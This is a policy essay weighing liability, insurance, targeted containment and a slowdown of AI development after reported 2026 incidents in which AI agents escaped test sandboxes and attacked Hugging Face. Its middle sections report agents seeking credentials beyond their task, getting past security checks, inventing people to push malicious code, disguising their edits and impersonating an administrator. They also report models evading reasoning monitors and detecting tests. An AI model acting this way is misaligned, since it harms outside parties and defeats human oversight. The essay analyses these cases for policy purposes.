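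The calculation also assumes that every victim finds out and wins its case. ComplexDiscovery reports that two breached organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusion. If victims succeed only half the time, expected payments halve, and the company needs about $1.1 billion in assets before the safeguard pays for itself.

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. If the law required $1 billion of cover, the insurer would save $9 million a year when the smaller company installed the safeguard, and could lower the premium enough to make the safeguard worth buying. The cover does not have to match the full loss, but the insurer has to be able to check that the safeguard exists and works. If it charged every developer the same premium, the company would save almost nothing by being careful, and the insurance would only make its victims more likely to get some money.

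### What insurers were willing to cover in 2026

Insurers were withdrawing from some AI risks before the escapes. In January ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, which covers businesses against ordinary claims by outsiders. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that the insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions.

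Infosecurity Magazine reports that cyber insurers have mostly moved in the other direction, confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as one. But a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim's cyber policy may well pay, because typical wording covers unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that the developer's cyber policy, by contrast, will not automatically cover attacks on others, and that its professional liability cover generally requires a wrongful act by the company.

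An insurer that pays a victim can usually take over the victim's claim and sue whoever caused the loss. This may deter a developer more than its own insurance does, since insurers have the money and lawyers to bring cases that a small victim would drop.

If a law required very large cover, developers might find few insurers willing to sell it. Insurers have little claims data to price the risk, and the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion last year, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. The $10 billion loss in the example is about two-thirds of that. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from the failure of one widely used model. If insurance were compulsory and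 insurers refused to provide it, the developer would have to stop working, so insurers would in effect set the pace of AI development.

### Liability as the main remedy

David Sacks would rely on liability instead of regulation. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote after Amodei's first essay, as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. A supporter of this approach argues in more detail on LawAI's blog that liability does not require society to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. Developers who expect to pay for harm have a reason to use their expertise to prevent it, and they know more about the technology than the officials who would write detailed rules.

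This is a good argument for making developers pay, but product liability fits the July breach poorly. It generally applies to products that a company has put on the market, and most of the agents at Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. Negligence or strict liability for dangerous activities would fit better, and Congress could write new rules. A Senate discussion draft from March would make AI developers liable under both negligence and strict liability, and would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

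Another objection is that liability would be too restrictive. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that American software has largely escaped tort claims and warns that exposing it to them could bring innovation to a halt. If so, liability would be a heavier alternative to pacing than its supporters describe. It could slow small developers with little money to defend lawsuits more than the leading ones.

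Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it cannot ensure safety alone. In a passage of his second essay that thezvi quotes, he argues that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. His standard is negligence, which is cheaper for a developer like Anthropic than strict liability would be. But he is right that liability is not enough, and the events of 2026 support him. The agents did little damage, so a victim that won every argument would recover little, even from a solvent developer. The computing cost of OpenAI's own investigation may well exceed any damages Hugging Face could prove. Courts award compensation only for harm that has occurred, so the damages would not reflect what more capable agents might do next time.

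## Do the escapes show that targeted measures are not enough?

Researchers told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, the repairs made since July only buy time. Put together from Amodei's essays and the employees' letter, the argument that leads from the escapes to an international agreement has five premises:

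1. The escapes reveal how models tend to behave, as well as how badly people isolated them.
2. The same behaviour does more damage in a more capable model.
3. Capability grows faster than containment improves.
4. A slowdown would give researchers time that makes AI safer.
5. Nobody can afford to slow down alone.

The 2026 evidence bears directly on the first three. Whether the extra time would be worth having depends on what would be given up to get it, and whether anyone can slow down alone depends on rivalry between companies and between states.

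### Faulty isolation or the models' own conduct

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick makes the fullest case that the fault was human. OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment and exposed another company to harm, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. In her view, the models got out because "someone left the door open". She also objects to OpenAI presenting the escape as a feat by models too capable to contain. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this kind of story "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises them.

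Klonick thinks this leads legislators to the wrong rules. After the breach, two members of Congress proposed that AI companies build kill switches. She prefers mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of containment and testing, company liability to outsiders, and security standards for internal tests. None of these requires anyone to believe that models are about to go rogue. She accepts that safety researchers had long warned of such an incident, but doesn't accept their explanation of it.

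Security specialists said much the same. Klonick quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that such a test belongs in an air-gapped environment, one with no internet connection. Jason Keirstead, an executive at LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need the proxy they escaped through. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026) that the system did the type of thing it was being tested to do and just found a different channel.

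Klonick, Guido and Bogen are right about the set-up, but they all commented in July, weeks before the outside investigators published their findings from the agents' transcripts. Those findings count against Bogen's description. The instructions warned the agents that any approach other than the specified vulnerability would fail. Wijk and colleagues had AI classifiers check between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that the agents had misunderstood, and found no agent that thought hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Agents also frequently reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both companies.

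As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had neither trained the main research model to comply with every request nor built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. Of the 100 attackers whose motives they classified, 66 showed an interest in acquiring infrastructure or credentials beyond any use for the task. Some of the conduct may have been misplaced obedience, since 25 of the 100 were acting on an assignment from another agent. Such obedience is still a tendency of the model, though it may be easier to train away.

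A lack of barriers also doesn't explain what agents do once they have access. The UK AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access on purpose, so they had no barrier to defeat. Because the cyber classifiers were also off, the programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes the most serious sequence, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade a real maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In a separate case in May, OpenAI's agents on the old wiki imitated an administrator by registering his username with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one.

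Willison implicitly concedes that models have a tendency to attack strangers, because he says nobody should be surprised when they do so with nothing to stop them. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, holds that models pursue a goal by any means available unless developers explicitly train them otherwise. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in Fortune (2026) that researchers had long expected this behaviour and still don't know how to prevent it. Both sides can therefore accept a weak version of the first premise: current models sometimes break rules they understand when they can't reach a goal legitimately and have few safeguards around them. They disagree about whether the tendency matters under ordinary conditions.

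The choice of remedy depends heavily on whether the hacks reflect uncontrollable technology or negligence, and experiments could help determine which is the case. The newsletter writer Alberto calls this distinction irrelevant to the political timing.

| Comparison | Expected if the set-up was mainly at fault | Expected if the models' tendencies were mainly at fault | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
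| Same model, with normal instructions and safeguards restored | Almost no attempts on outside systems | Frequent attempts continue | OpenAI found a drop of more than a hundredfold, in a preliminary test of its own |
| Same model, with solvable tasks | Almost no attempts | Attempts whenever cheating is easier | No direct comparison published |
| Different models in the same set-up | Similar rates | Very different rates | Most of the UK institute's incidents came from one of seven models |
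| Same model, before and after training that rewards cheating | Little change | A clear rise | Anthropic found a clear rise, in simulation |

OpenAI's drop favours Klonick's reading, at least for models used as the company intends, but the UK result favours the other reading. However, the institute (AISI) spread its 122 runs over seven models and two simulated networks, so each model had few runs. A more skilled model might also cause more incidents because more of its attempts succeed.

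Knowing where the behaviour came from would help most. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR thinks investigators should ask: whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned fixes would address its causes. The terms of the July investigation excluded these questions, along with whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not run new tests on the research model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. If so, somebody had identified a cause in the training as well as in the sandbox.

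So far there is good evidence for the weak version of the premise, but not for the stronger version, that these models would behave like this in everyday use.

### Damage from more capable models

The expected harm from a model depends on how often it misbehaves and how much damage it does each time. A model that is better at hacking can do more damage, but developers also train newer models to behave better. More capable models are therefore more dangerous overall only if the damage per incident grows by a larger factor than the frequency of misbehaviour falls.

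The most worrying measurement comes from a simulated test of GPT-6 Astra that AISI published on 28 September. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, published by The Next Web in September 2026, reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, against targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install, so one break-in can reach everyone who uses that software.

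The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so customers should not expect a rate anywhere near 29.2%. No real software was at risk, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave better or worse than it would outside one. The figures also count completed attacks, which depend on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. If both models had tried in 40% of runs, Sol would have succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. The whole increase would then come from skill, which would directly support the second premise. If Astra tried more often than Sol, its training to stay in scope did not carry over to this setting. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish greater skill from more frequent attempts.

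OpenAI, however, says its own tests show that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol. If Sol had the same number of tasks, Astra misbehaved a little less than half as often, and its average incident would have to do more than twice as much damage as Sol's for expected harm to be higher. Astra's flagged cases included extracting a service credential to read Slack messages and altering a deployment script to get round a production safeguard. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

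These results are compatible because OpenAI covered a wide range of work, while AISI examined one dangerous kind of behaviour. A model can behave better on average but worse when the stakes are highest, and its high-stakes behaviour matters more for catastrophic risk.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides outside evidence that the skill itself is growing. Irregular set models to attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did substantially better than the comparison model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any at the top level, called Elite. Irregular sells this kind of testing to AI companies and thanks OpenAI for its cooperation, but it also reported that Astra failed every Elite challenge, which weakens the suspicion that the growth in capability is mainly hype.

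### The botnet forecast

Given this growth, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm like July's could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under remote control. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The period he names runs from about March to September 2027, so it is too early to check his forecast.

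He bases it on the July swarm's degree of misalignment, which he holds constant, and the accelerating growth of capability. He presents it as a worry about what could happen, without giving a probability. In the passage, he does not calculate how many machines a swarm could take over or how long defenders would need to remove it.

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, an estimate discussed below, it grows about 2.7-fold in six months and about sevenfold in twelve. In July several hundred agents spent days getting into one company, after finding some of its users' credentials in public. Models that can handle tasks up to seven times as long could plausibly break into several companies at once, or into better defended ones. Holding a large part of the internet while everyone else tries to take it back is a different kind of problem, and Irregular's results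 don't suggest that Astra is close to solving it. But building a botnet doesn't require elite skill against every target, because many machines are badly secured.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the three outside investigators, calls the breach a major warning shot, and possibly the last. According to Moody, she thinks frontier agents will probably be able within six months to set up a covert, lasting operation inside the AI company that runs them. Compared with the cheating that researchers saw half a year earlier, she says, the breach feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

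Her view deserves weight because the evidence changed her mind. She had expected a few escaped agents that left each other notes, and found 1,200 organised into teams. But "more than halfway" is an impression, and two points on an undefined scale can't show the rate of change. She says the agents' behaviour had grown more worrying in its scale, cooperation, ambition of goals and deceptiveness. Researchers could try to measure each of these in successive models, which would turn her impression into a forecast that others can check.

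### Whether capability outpaces containment

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the 4.2-month doubling time used above. That figure is for METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes four times out of five, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's tasks are not specifically about hacking. On AISI's own cyber tasks, this year's models have performed above the trend since 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the newest measurements are the least reliable.

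To conclude that capability is outpacing containment, we would need a similar series for containment. It could use the same unit: how many hours would a skilled attacker starting inside the sandbox need for an even chance of getting out? If the attackers' horizon doubles every *a* months and that resistance doubles every *b* months, then the attackers' advantage doubles every

1 / (1/*a* − 1/*b*)

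months, provided *a* is smaller than *b*. With *a* at 4.2 and *b* at 12, it would double about every six and a half months. If *b* were smaller than *a*, the defenders would be gaining. The 12 is invented for the example, because nobody appears to publish such a measure.

The strength of containment may not change smoothly. One forgotten connection can let a model escape a sandbox that would otherwise have held for years. But an air-gapped machine has no network connection to exploit, however skilled the model is. By running the most dangerous hacking tests on such machines, developers could probably keep them contained for a long time as models improve, though the tests would be less realistic. They can't do this for agents that customers use to browse the web or write software. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for agents in everyday use than for the tests in which most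 of the known escapes occurred.

The few known facts about OpenAI's containment mostly show improvement. In July, its agents had been online for 11 days before its monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery. In September, OpenAI stopped the run within hours. But the two cases differ in too many ways to establish a trend, and the second involved only one agent.

OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading the text in which a model reasons, but OpenAI has found that models of Astra's class can evade these monitors under adversarial conditions. So far this has happened mostly when testers told the model to evade them, and mostly on tasks that need little reasoning. If models later learn to do this without being told to, monitoring that works today would become less effective even if no one changed it.

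More capable models also help defenders. Hugging Face used a language model to help catch the July attack, and OpenAI used teams of agents to look for holes in its research systems. Defenders can search their own systems before an attack, with full access to the design. But they have to find nearly every hole, and OpenAI's search in August missed the one that mattered in September. AISI, which is expert in such tests, still listed unfinished work on its own test environment on 1 October.

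So the third premise is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. A developer could test it fairly easily by having each new model try to break out of the sandbox meant for its successor and publishing how long it took. If that time kept shrinking despite repairs to the sandbox, the case for slowing down would be much stronger.

### AI-led research as a separate reason for pacing

Amodei's other reason for pacing does not depend on the escapes. He believes AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its next generation, and that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

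Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work.

Both figures come from Anthropic, which is arguing for a conclusion and acknowledges that it used its own models to rate who leads each piece of work. Even at face value, the figures are limited evidence about speed. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That larger speedup is possible if AI also speeds up the work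 that people lead. METR's estimate is better evidence for Amodei's claim than either of Anthropic's figures.

There is also evidence that AI agents can do good engineering without yet doing good research. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two case studies can't establish much, and stronger models have appeared since.

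If AI were already driving a sharp acceleration, that acceleration should eventually be visible in the models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. The best score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch's September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch finds since September 2024. The acceleration Amodei describes was therefore not yet clear in public results by September. He could still be right, because his claim covers only the months since the summer and may rest on models that Anthropic has not released.

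### How much each reason supports alone

Without the escapes, the argument about AI-led research would still hold, and so would the case for a waiting period, which restricts the use of new models for that research. But fast progress does harm only if something goes wrong that people could have fixed with more time. The evidence for that would then come mainly from simulations, such as AISI's test of Astra and Anthropic's training experiment, and from people misusing AI. Those are serious grounds for concern, but a government would find it harder to justify a burdensome agreement without examples of real systems escaping.

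Suppose the escapes are the only evidence and AI does not speed up research. Developers would then have more time between generations to find holes and correct training, so the third premise would be weaker. The escapes would still support isolation, monitoring, disclosure and a duty to stop when containment fails, much as Klonick recommends. They would also support extending the rules to models that companies use only internally, which most AI laws do not cover. AI Central complains that the remedies companies and senators proposed in September don't address sandbox design or test protocols. This is a little unfair, since embedded evaluators could inspect both, but a general limit on the pace of AI would be an indirect way to fix a flaw in a package server.

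The case for pacing is strongest when the two reasons are combined. The escapes are evidence that models can misbehave in ways their developers miss for weeks, and faster research would leave less time to find the cause before the next model arrives. Someone who accepts both can reasonably want a slowdown before anyone has measured how well containment works, because clear measurements may come too late to act on. This is a reason for caution under uncertainty, but it doesn't establish that targeted measures are not enough. The escapes show only that particular safeguards failed, and better ones might work.

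## Proportionality: weighing a slowdown against narrower measures

Governments have to choose before anyone knows whether better safeguards would be enough. European law has a test for whether a measure goes too far. As Lenaerts (2021), in *Proportionality as a matrix principle promoting the effectiveness of EU law*, explains, public authorities must not do more than they need to in order to achieve a public aim. ACA-Europe's *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from the association of the EU's highest administrative courts, divides the test into three parts:

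1. *Suitability*: the measure can achieve its aim.
2. *Necessity*: no less restrictive measure is available that would do so.
3. *Proportionality in the narrow sense*: the benefit of achieving the aim exceeds the harm the measure does.

The EU's top court does not always apply the third part of the proportionality test strictly. Max-EuP 2012's *Principle of Proportionality*, an encyclopedia entry, reports criticism since the 1990s that the court neglects this part and leaves EU institutions wide discretion, as in a 1994 case about banana imports. Judges would probably be just as reluctant to overrule a legislature's forecast about AI, so the test is more useful here as a checklist for the people who write the rules.

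Whether a slowdown is proportionate depends on its aim. Slowing the whole field is a roundabout way to keep agents inside their test environments. But sandboxes and contracts may not be enough to stop future models from causing a catastrophe through faults nobody has found yet, and extra time could help. Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter want to prevent such a catastrophe, while critics who point to a misconfigured sandbox are mostly thinking about containing agents during tests.

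### Whether a slowdown would make AI safer

Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly if companies use the time well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the four uses he has in mind: better monitoring, sandboxes and training environments; alignment research; interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; and better testing. thezvi complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make the risks very small.

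There is some evidence that safety work on current models is productive. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, cites an example in its August 2026 report on AI-led research. Anthropic had its models propose and test hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

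This result is encouraging, but it covers one problem with a measurable score, and only two people took part in the comparison. Researchers have no similar score for measuring whether a model is hiding its aims. Opponents of a slowdown can also use the result to argue that if models do much of the safety research, holding back better models could slow progress on safety. A waiting period avoids most of this conflict if it exempts safety research, as Anthropic's does.

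The proposed measures would also gain less time than Amodei wants. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates of the delays from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to one pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

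These forecasts are uncertain, and the first generously assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, five months is well short of a year. Amodei's other principles might add to the delay, especially the power to block training at a capability threshold.

Some critics think even the full year or two would not be enough. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's wait to slowing down to 85. He wants the driver to stop. The comparison is convincing if researchers can't learn where the danger lies while development continues. Amodei thinks they can, because they can learn so much from current models about how alignment goes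 wrong.

A waiting period also doesn't oblige companies to do safety research, and they could spend it on new products or on preparing their next model with older tools. A rule that requires evidence of safety before development continues gives them a stronger reason to do that research.

A long pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Suppose the supply of AI chips doubles every year, and a two-year pause stops training but not chip production. When the pause ends, developers have four times as much computing power and can skip the intermediate models that researchers might have learned from. Supporters of a pause reply that it should also limit chips and research on algorithms, but that would make it considerably more restrictive. A waiting period has less of this problem because training continues.

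### Whether less careful developers would gain

If only careful developers slow down, less careful ones could end up with the most capable models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American work. The estimate builds on a calculation by IFP. The leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation.

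ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute or AI-led research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, since Chinese companies would have less to copy. But the evidence on distillation is scarce, and US companies are already trying to prevent it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If such defences hold, Chinese companies will fall further behind anyway, but an American slowdown will then do less to slow them.

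The less careful developer may also be American. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is an argument for binding every company, whether through a slowdown or targeted measures. Monitoring is expensive, so a company can save money by skipping it unless the law requires everyone to do it.

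Targeted measures serve the narrower aim well. For each of the five incidents compared earlier, at least one existing kind of measure would probably have prevented it. Targeted measures are less certain to prevent a catastrophe, particularly where they rely on tests. Rodriguez reports that, about half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Stops at capability thresholds have the same weakness, because the evidence for letting a developer continue would come partly from tests, but network isolation does not depend on how the model behaves in a test.

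### Looking for a less restrictive measure

A milder measure makes a slowdown unnecessary only if it would achieve about as much. IFP has looked for such measures in detail, and its authors have doubts about pacing. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, write that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if governments implement it badly. They want any policy adopted now to meet five criteria:

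1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if AI-led research turns out not to be dangerous.
4. It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It does not create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

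IFP wrote these criteria for preparatory policies, but they also help compare the main proposals. The entries below are judgements. The last column refers to the MIRI treaty, which would cap training compute and limit research.

| Criterion | Compulsory isolation and monitoring | 60-to-90-day waiting period | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only dangerous work | Mostly, if limited to risky tests and training | Partly, since it covers stronger models whether or not they are dangerous | No, it covers all large training runs |
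| Lets existing AI spread | Yes | Yes | Partly, since existing models stay in use but large groups of chips need monitoring |
| Worth having if the danger is small | Yes, it also prevents ordinary security failures | Probably not | No |
| Avoids penalising caution | Yes, among companies under the same law | Yes, among companies under the same law | Yes, if all the leading AI countries join |
| Hard to misuse | Fairly | Less so, if an agency can extend the wait | No, it gives officials control over chips and research |

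Isolation and monitoring score best in the table, but its criteria mostly measure how costly and restrictive a policy is and don't measure how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Supporters of a slowdown can therefore accept every entry and still think isolation and monitoring are inadequate.

If pacing becomes necessary, IFP would prefer to redirect research rather than stop it. The government would first specify which kinds of AI-led research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. Once a company passed that level, incentives would encourage it to move computing power and staff to running existing models for customers, developing new applications, or making AI and society safer. A company might, for example, switch chips from automated experiments on new training methods to alignment research. IFP expects that under this system AI could still improve much faster than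 it does today, but without a major jump in capability every day.

Redirection is less wasteful than a stop because the chips and researchers stay in use. But IFP has not yet worked out the thresholds, or which incentives would be strong enough to make a company give up a chance to automate AI research before its rivals. Companies could also relabel their work, since a better programming assistant is a new application that also helps build the next model. Redirection could therefore easily achieve less than a waiting period.

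A slowdown in one country is also less restrictive than an international agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later. If alignment research needs only one extra year and ChinaTalk is right about the lead, the United States might manage without a treaty. If the research needs many years, no country has a long enough lead to slow down alone. The case for an international agreement therefore depends heavily on how long the research takes, and estimates differ widely.

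### A break-even calculation

An agreement is worth its cost if

Δ*p* × *L* > *C* + *R*

where Δ*p* is the amount by which it lowers the probability of a disaster, *L* is the loss the disaster would cause, *C* is the cost of delay and *R* is the expected cost of any new risks the agreement creates. All the figures that follow are illustrative.

Suppose the delay costs $1 trillion, a little under 1% of a year's world output, and the agreement creates no new risks. If the botnet that Amodei fears would do $500 billion of damage, preventing it for certain would save half of what the delay costs. For a catastrophe that would cause $100 trillion of losses, the agreement would break even if it lowered the probability of that catastrophe by one percentage point, for example from 3% to 2%.

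For comparison, suppose a worldwide programme of better containment costs $20 billion.

| Loss from the disaster | Fall in probability needed to cover a $1 trillion delay | Fall needed to cover $20 billion of containment |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Impossible (200 percentage points) | 4 points |
| $10 trillion | 10 points | 0.2 points |
| $100 trillion | 1 point | 0.02 points |

The botnet alone would therefore justify substantial spending on containment, but not a trillion-dollar slowdown. Amodei's case for pacing depends on the larger disasters he thinks could follow, or on a slowdown reducing several risks at once.

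If a slowdown creates new risks, the agreement must reduce the original risk by more to be justified. If slowing down added a 0.3% chance that a less careful developer would take the lead and cause a $100 trillion disaster, *R* would be $300 billion, and the agreement would have to lower the original risk by 1.3 percentage points.

The calculation also changes if containment comes first. Suppose the chance of a $100 trillion disaster is 3% with neither measure, 1.5% with containment alone and 1% with both. Together, the two measures would prevent an expected loss of $2 trillion at a cost of $1.02 trillion. But containment alone would prevent $1.5 trillion of that loss, so the slowdown would add only $500 billion in benefit for its $1 trillion cost. If containment alone lowered the risk only to 2.5%, the slowdown would add $1.5 trillion and be worthwhile. A slowdown should therefore be judged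 by what it adds to good containment, which could be a lot if containment needs more time to work.

### What delay would cost

The cost of delaying more capable AI depends on how much it would contribute and how long the delay lasts. If it would add $3 trillion a year to the world economy, a four-month delay would cost $1 trillion. Lifland predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay white-collar automation by roughly four months. A two-year delay would cost $6 trillion, and an agreement would have to reduce the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by six percentage points to offset that cost.

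People would keep many of AI's benefits during a slowdown. Rodriguez argues that today's models could still transform science, medicine and the economy, and that businesses could go on finding new uses for them. A delay would therefore do less harm, though some benefits, perhaps including the cures Amodei hopes for, may depend on models that don't exist yet.

A company's losses can also overstate society's losses. OpenAI counted its September pause as a competitive cost, but if a customer switches to another developer's model, that developer gains the sale and the customer still gets the benefit. Society loses when nobody can offer the better model, or when useful work takes longer.

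How much a policy would delay progress also depends on the baseline. thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks most signatories of the July letter want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents want it to, and want to avoid only an extreme acceleration. He quotes Daniel Eth, who likens a pause to braking and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to the car. Such pacing might not slow AI at all relative to today's pace, but it could slow it a great deal relative to a future in which AI rapidly improves itself, which is also when the danger is greatest. If research never accelerates much, a rule that applies only above a high threshold causes little delay, whereas a fixed waiting period still delays every generation.

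### What money leaves out

Delay can lead to deaths that more capable AI would have prevented. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a four-month delay would result in about 200,000 more deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, an agreement would have to lower the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by two percentage points. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, a reduction of 0.0025 percentage points would be enough.

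So anyone who thinks extinction is a real possibility can justify a long delay with a very small reduction in its probability. The argument is strong if the change is real, but nobody can measure a difference of 0.0025 points. The same reasoning could justify rushing if someone claimed a similarly small chance that advanced AI would prevent extinction from another cause. When such small numbers decide the result, the calculation mostly reflects people's initial assumptions.

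A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Patients who need a cure soon would bear much of the harm from a slowdown, while younger people and later generations would get much of the protection. People in countries with no frontier AI companies would face the risk of disaster without any say in it. The formula also puts no value on people's ability to decide how AI changes their lives, which is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting more time.

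### Which mistake is easier to undo

A government that slows AI needlessly can repeal the rule and let research resume, but it can't bring back people who died waiting for a treatment, and it may not recover a lost technological lead. Agencies and powers created for a short slowdown can also outlast the reason for them. These losses grow with time, so a needless 60-day wait is much easier to undo than a needless halt of several decades.

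Acting too late can also be a recoverable mistake. After a botnet attack, companies and governments could rebuild their systems, at great expense. But they could not take back a dangerous model once copies of its weights had spread, or regain control from a system that could stop them. When the harm would be irreversible, a temporary slowdown that proves unnecessary is a safer mistake than acting too late.

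Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. The pause is therefore partly reversible, but negotiating would use up some of the American lead, which is only months long.

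Waiting can also lead to worse rules. IFP warns that if AI causes serious disruption before governments have prepared, public pressure could produce badly designed laws, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Such a ban would slow dangerous research, but it would also limit the computing power available for safety work and ordinary services.

### Preparing to slow down without doing so yet

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for the option to gain time, and IFP's 23 recommendations are largely a plan for creating that option. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines for a rapid rise in capabilities. The guidelines would set risk thresholds, specify how much human oversight AI-led research needs, and describe how companies could redirect staff and computing power while staying in business. IFP does not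 think the automation of AI research yet justifies putting them into effect.

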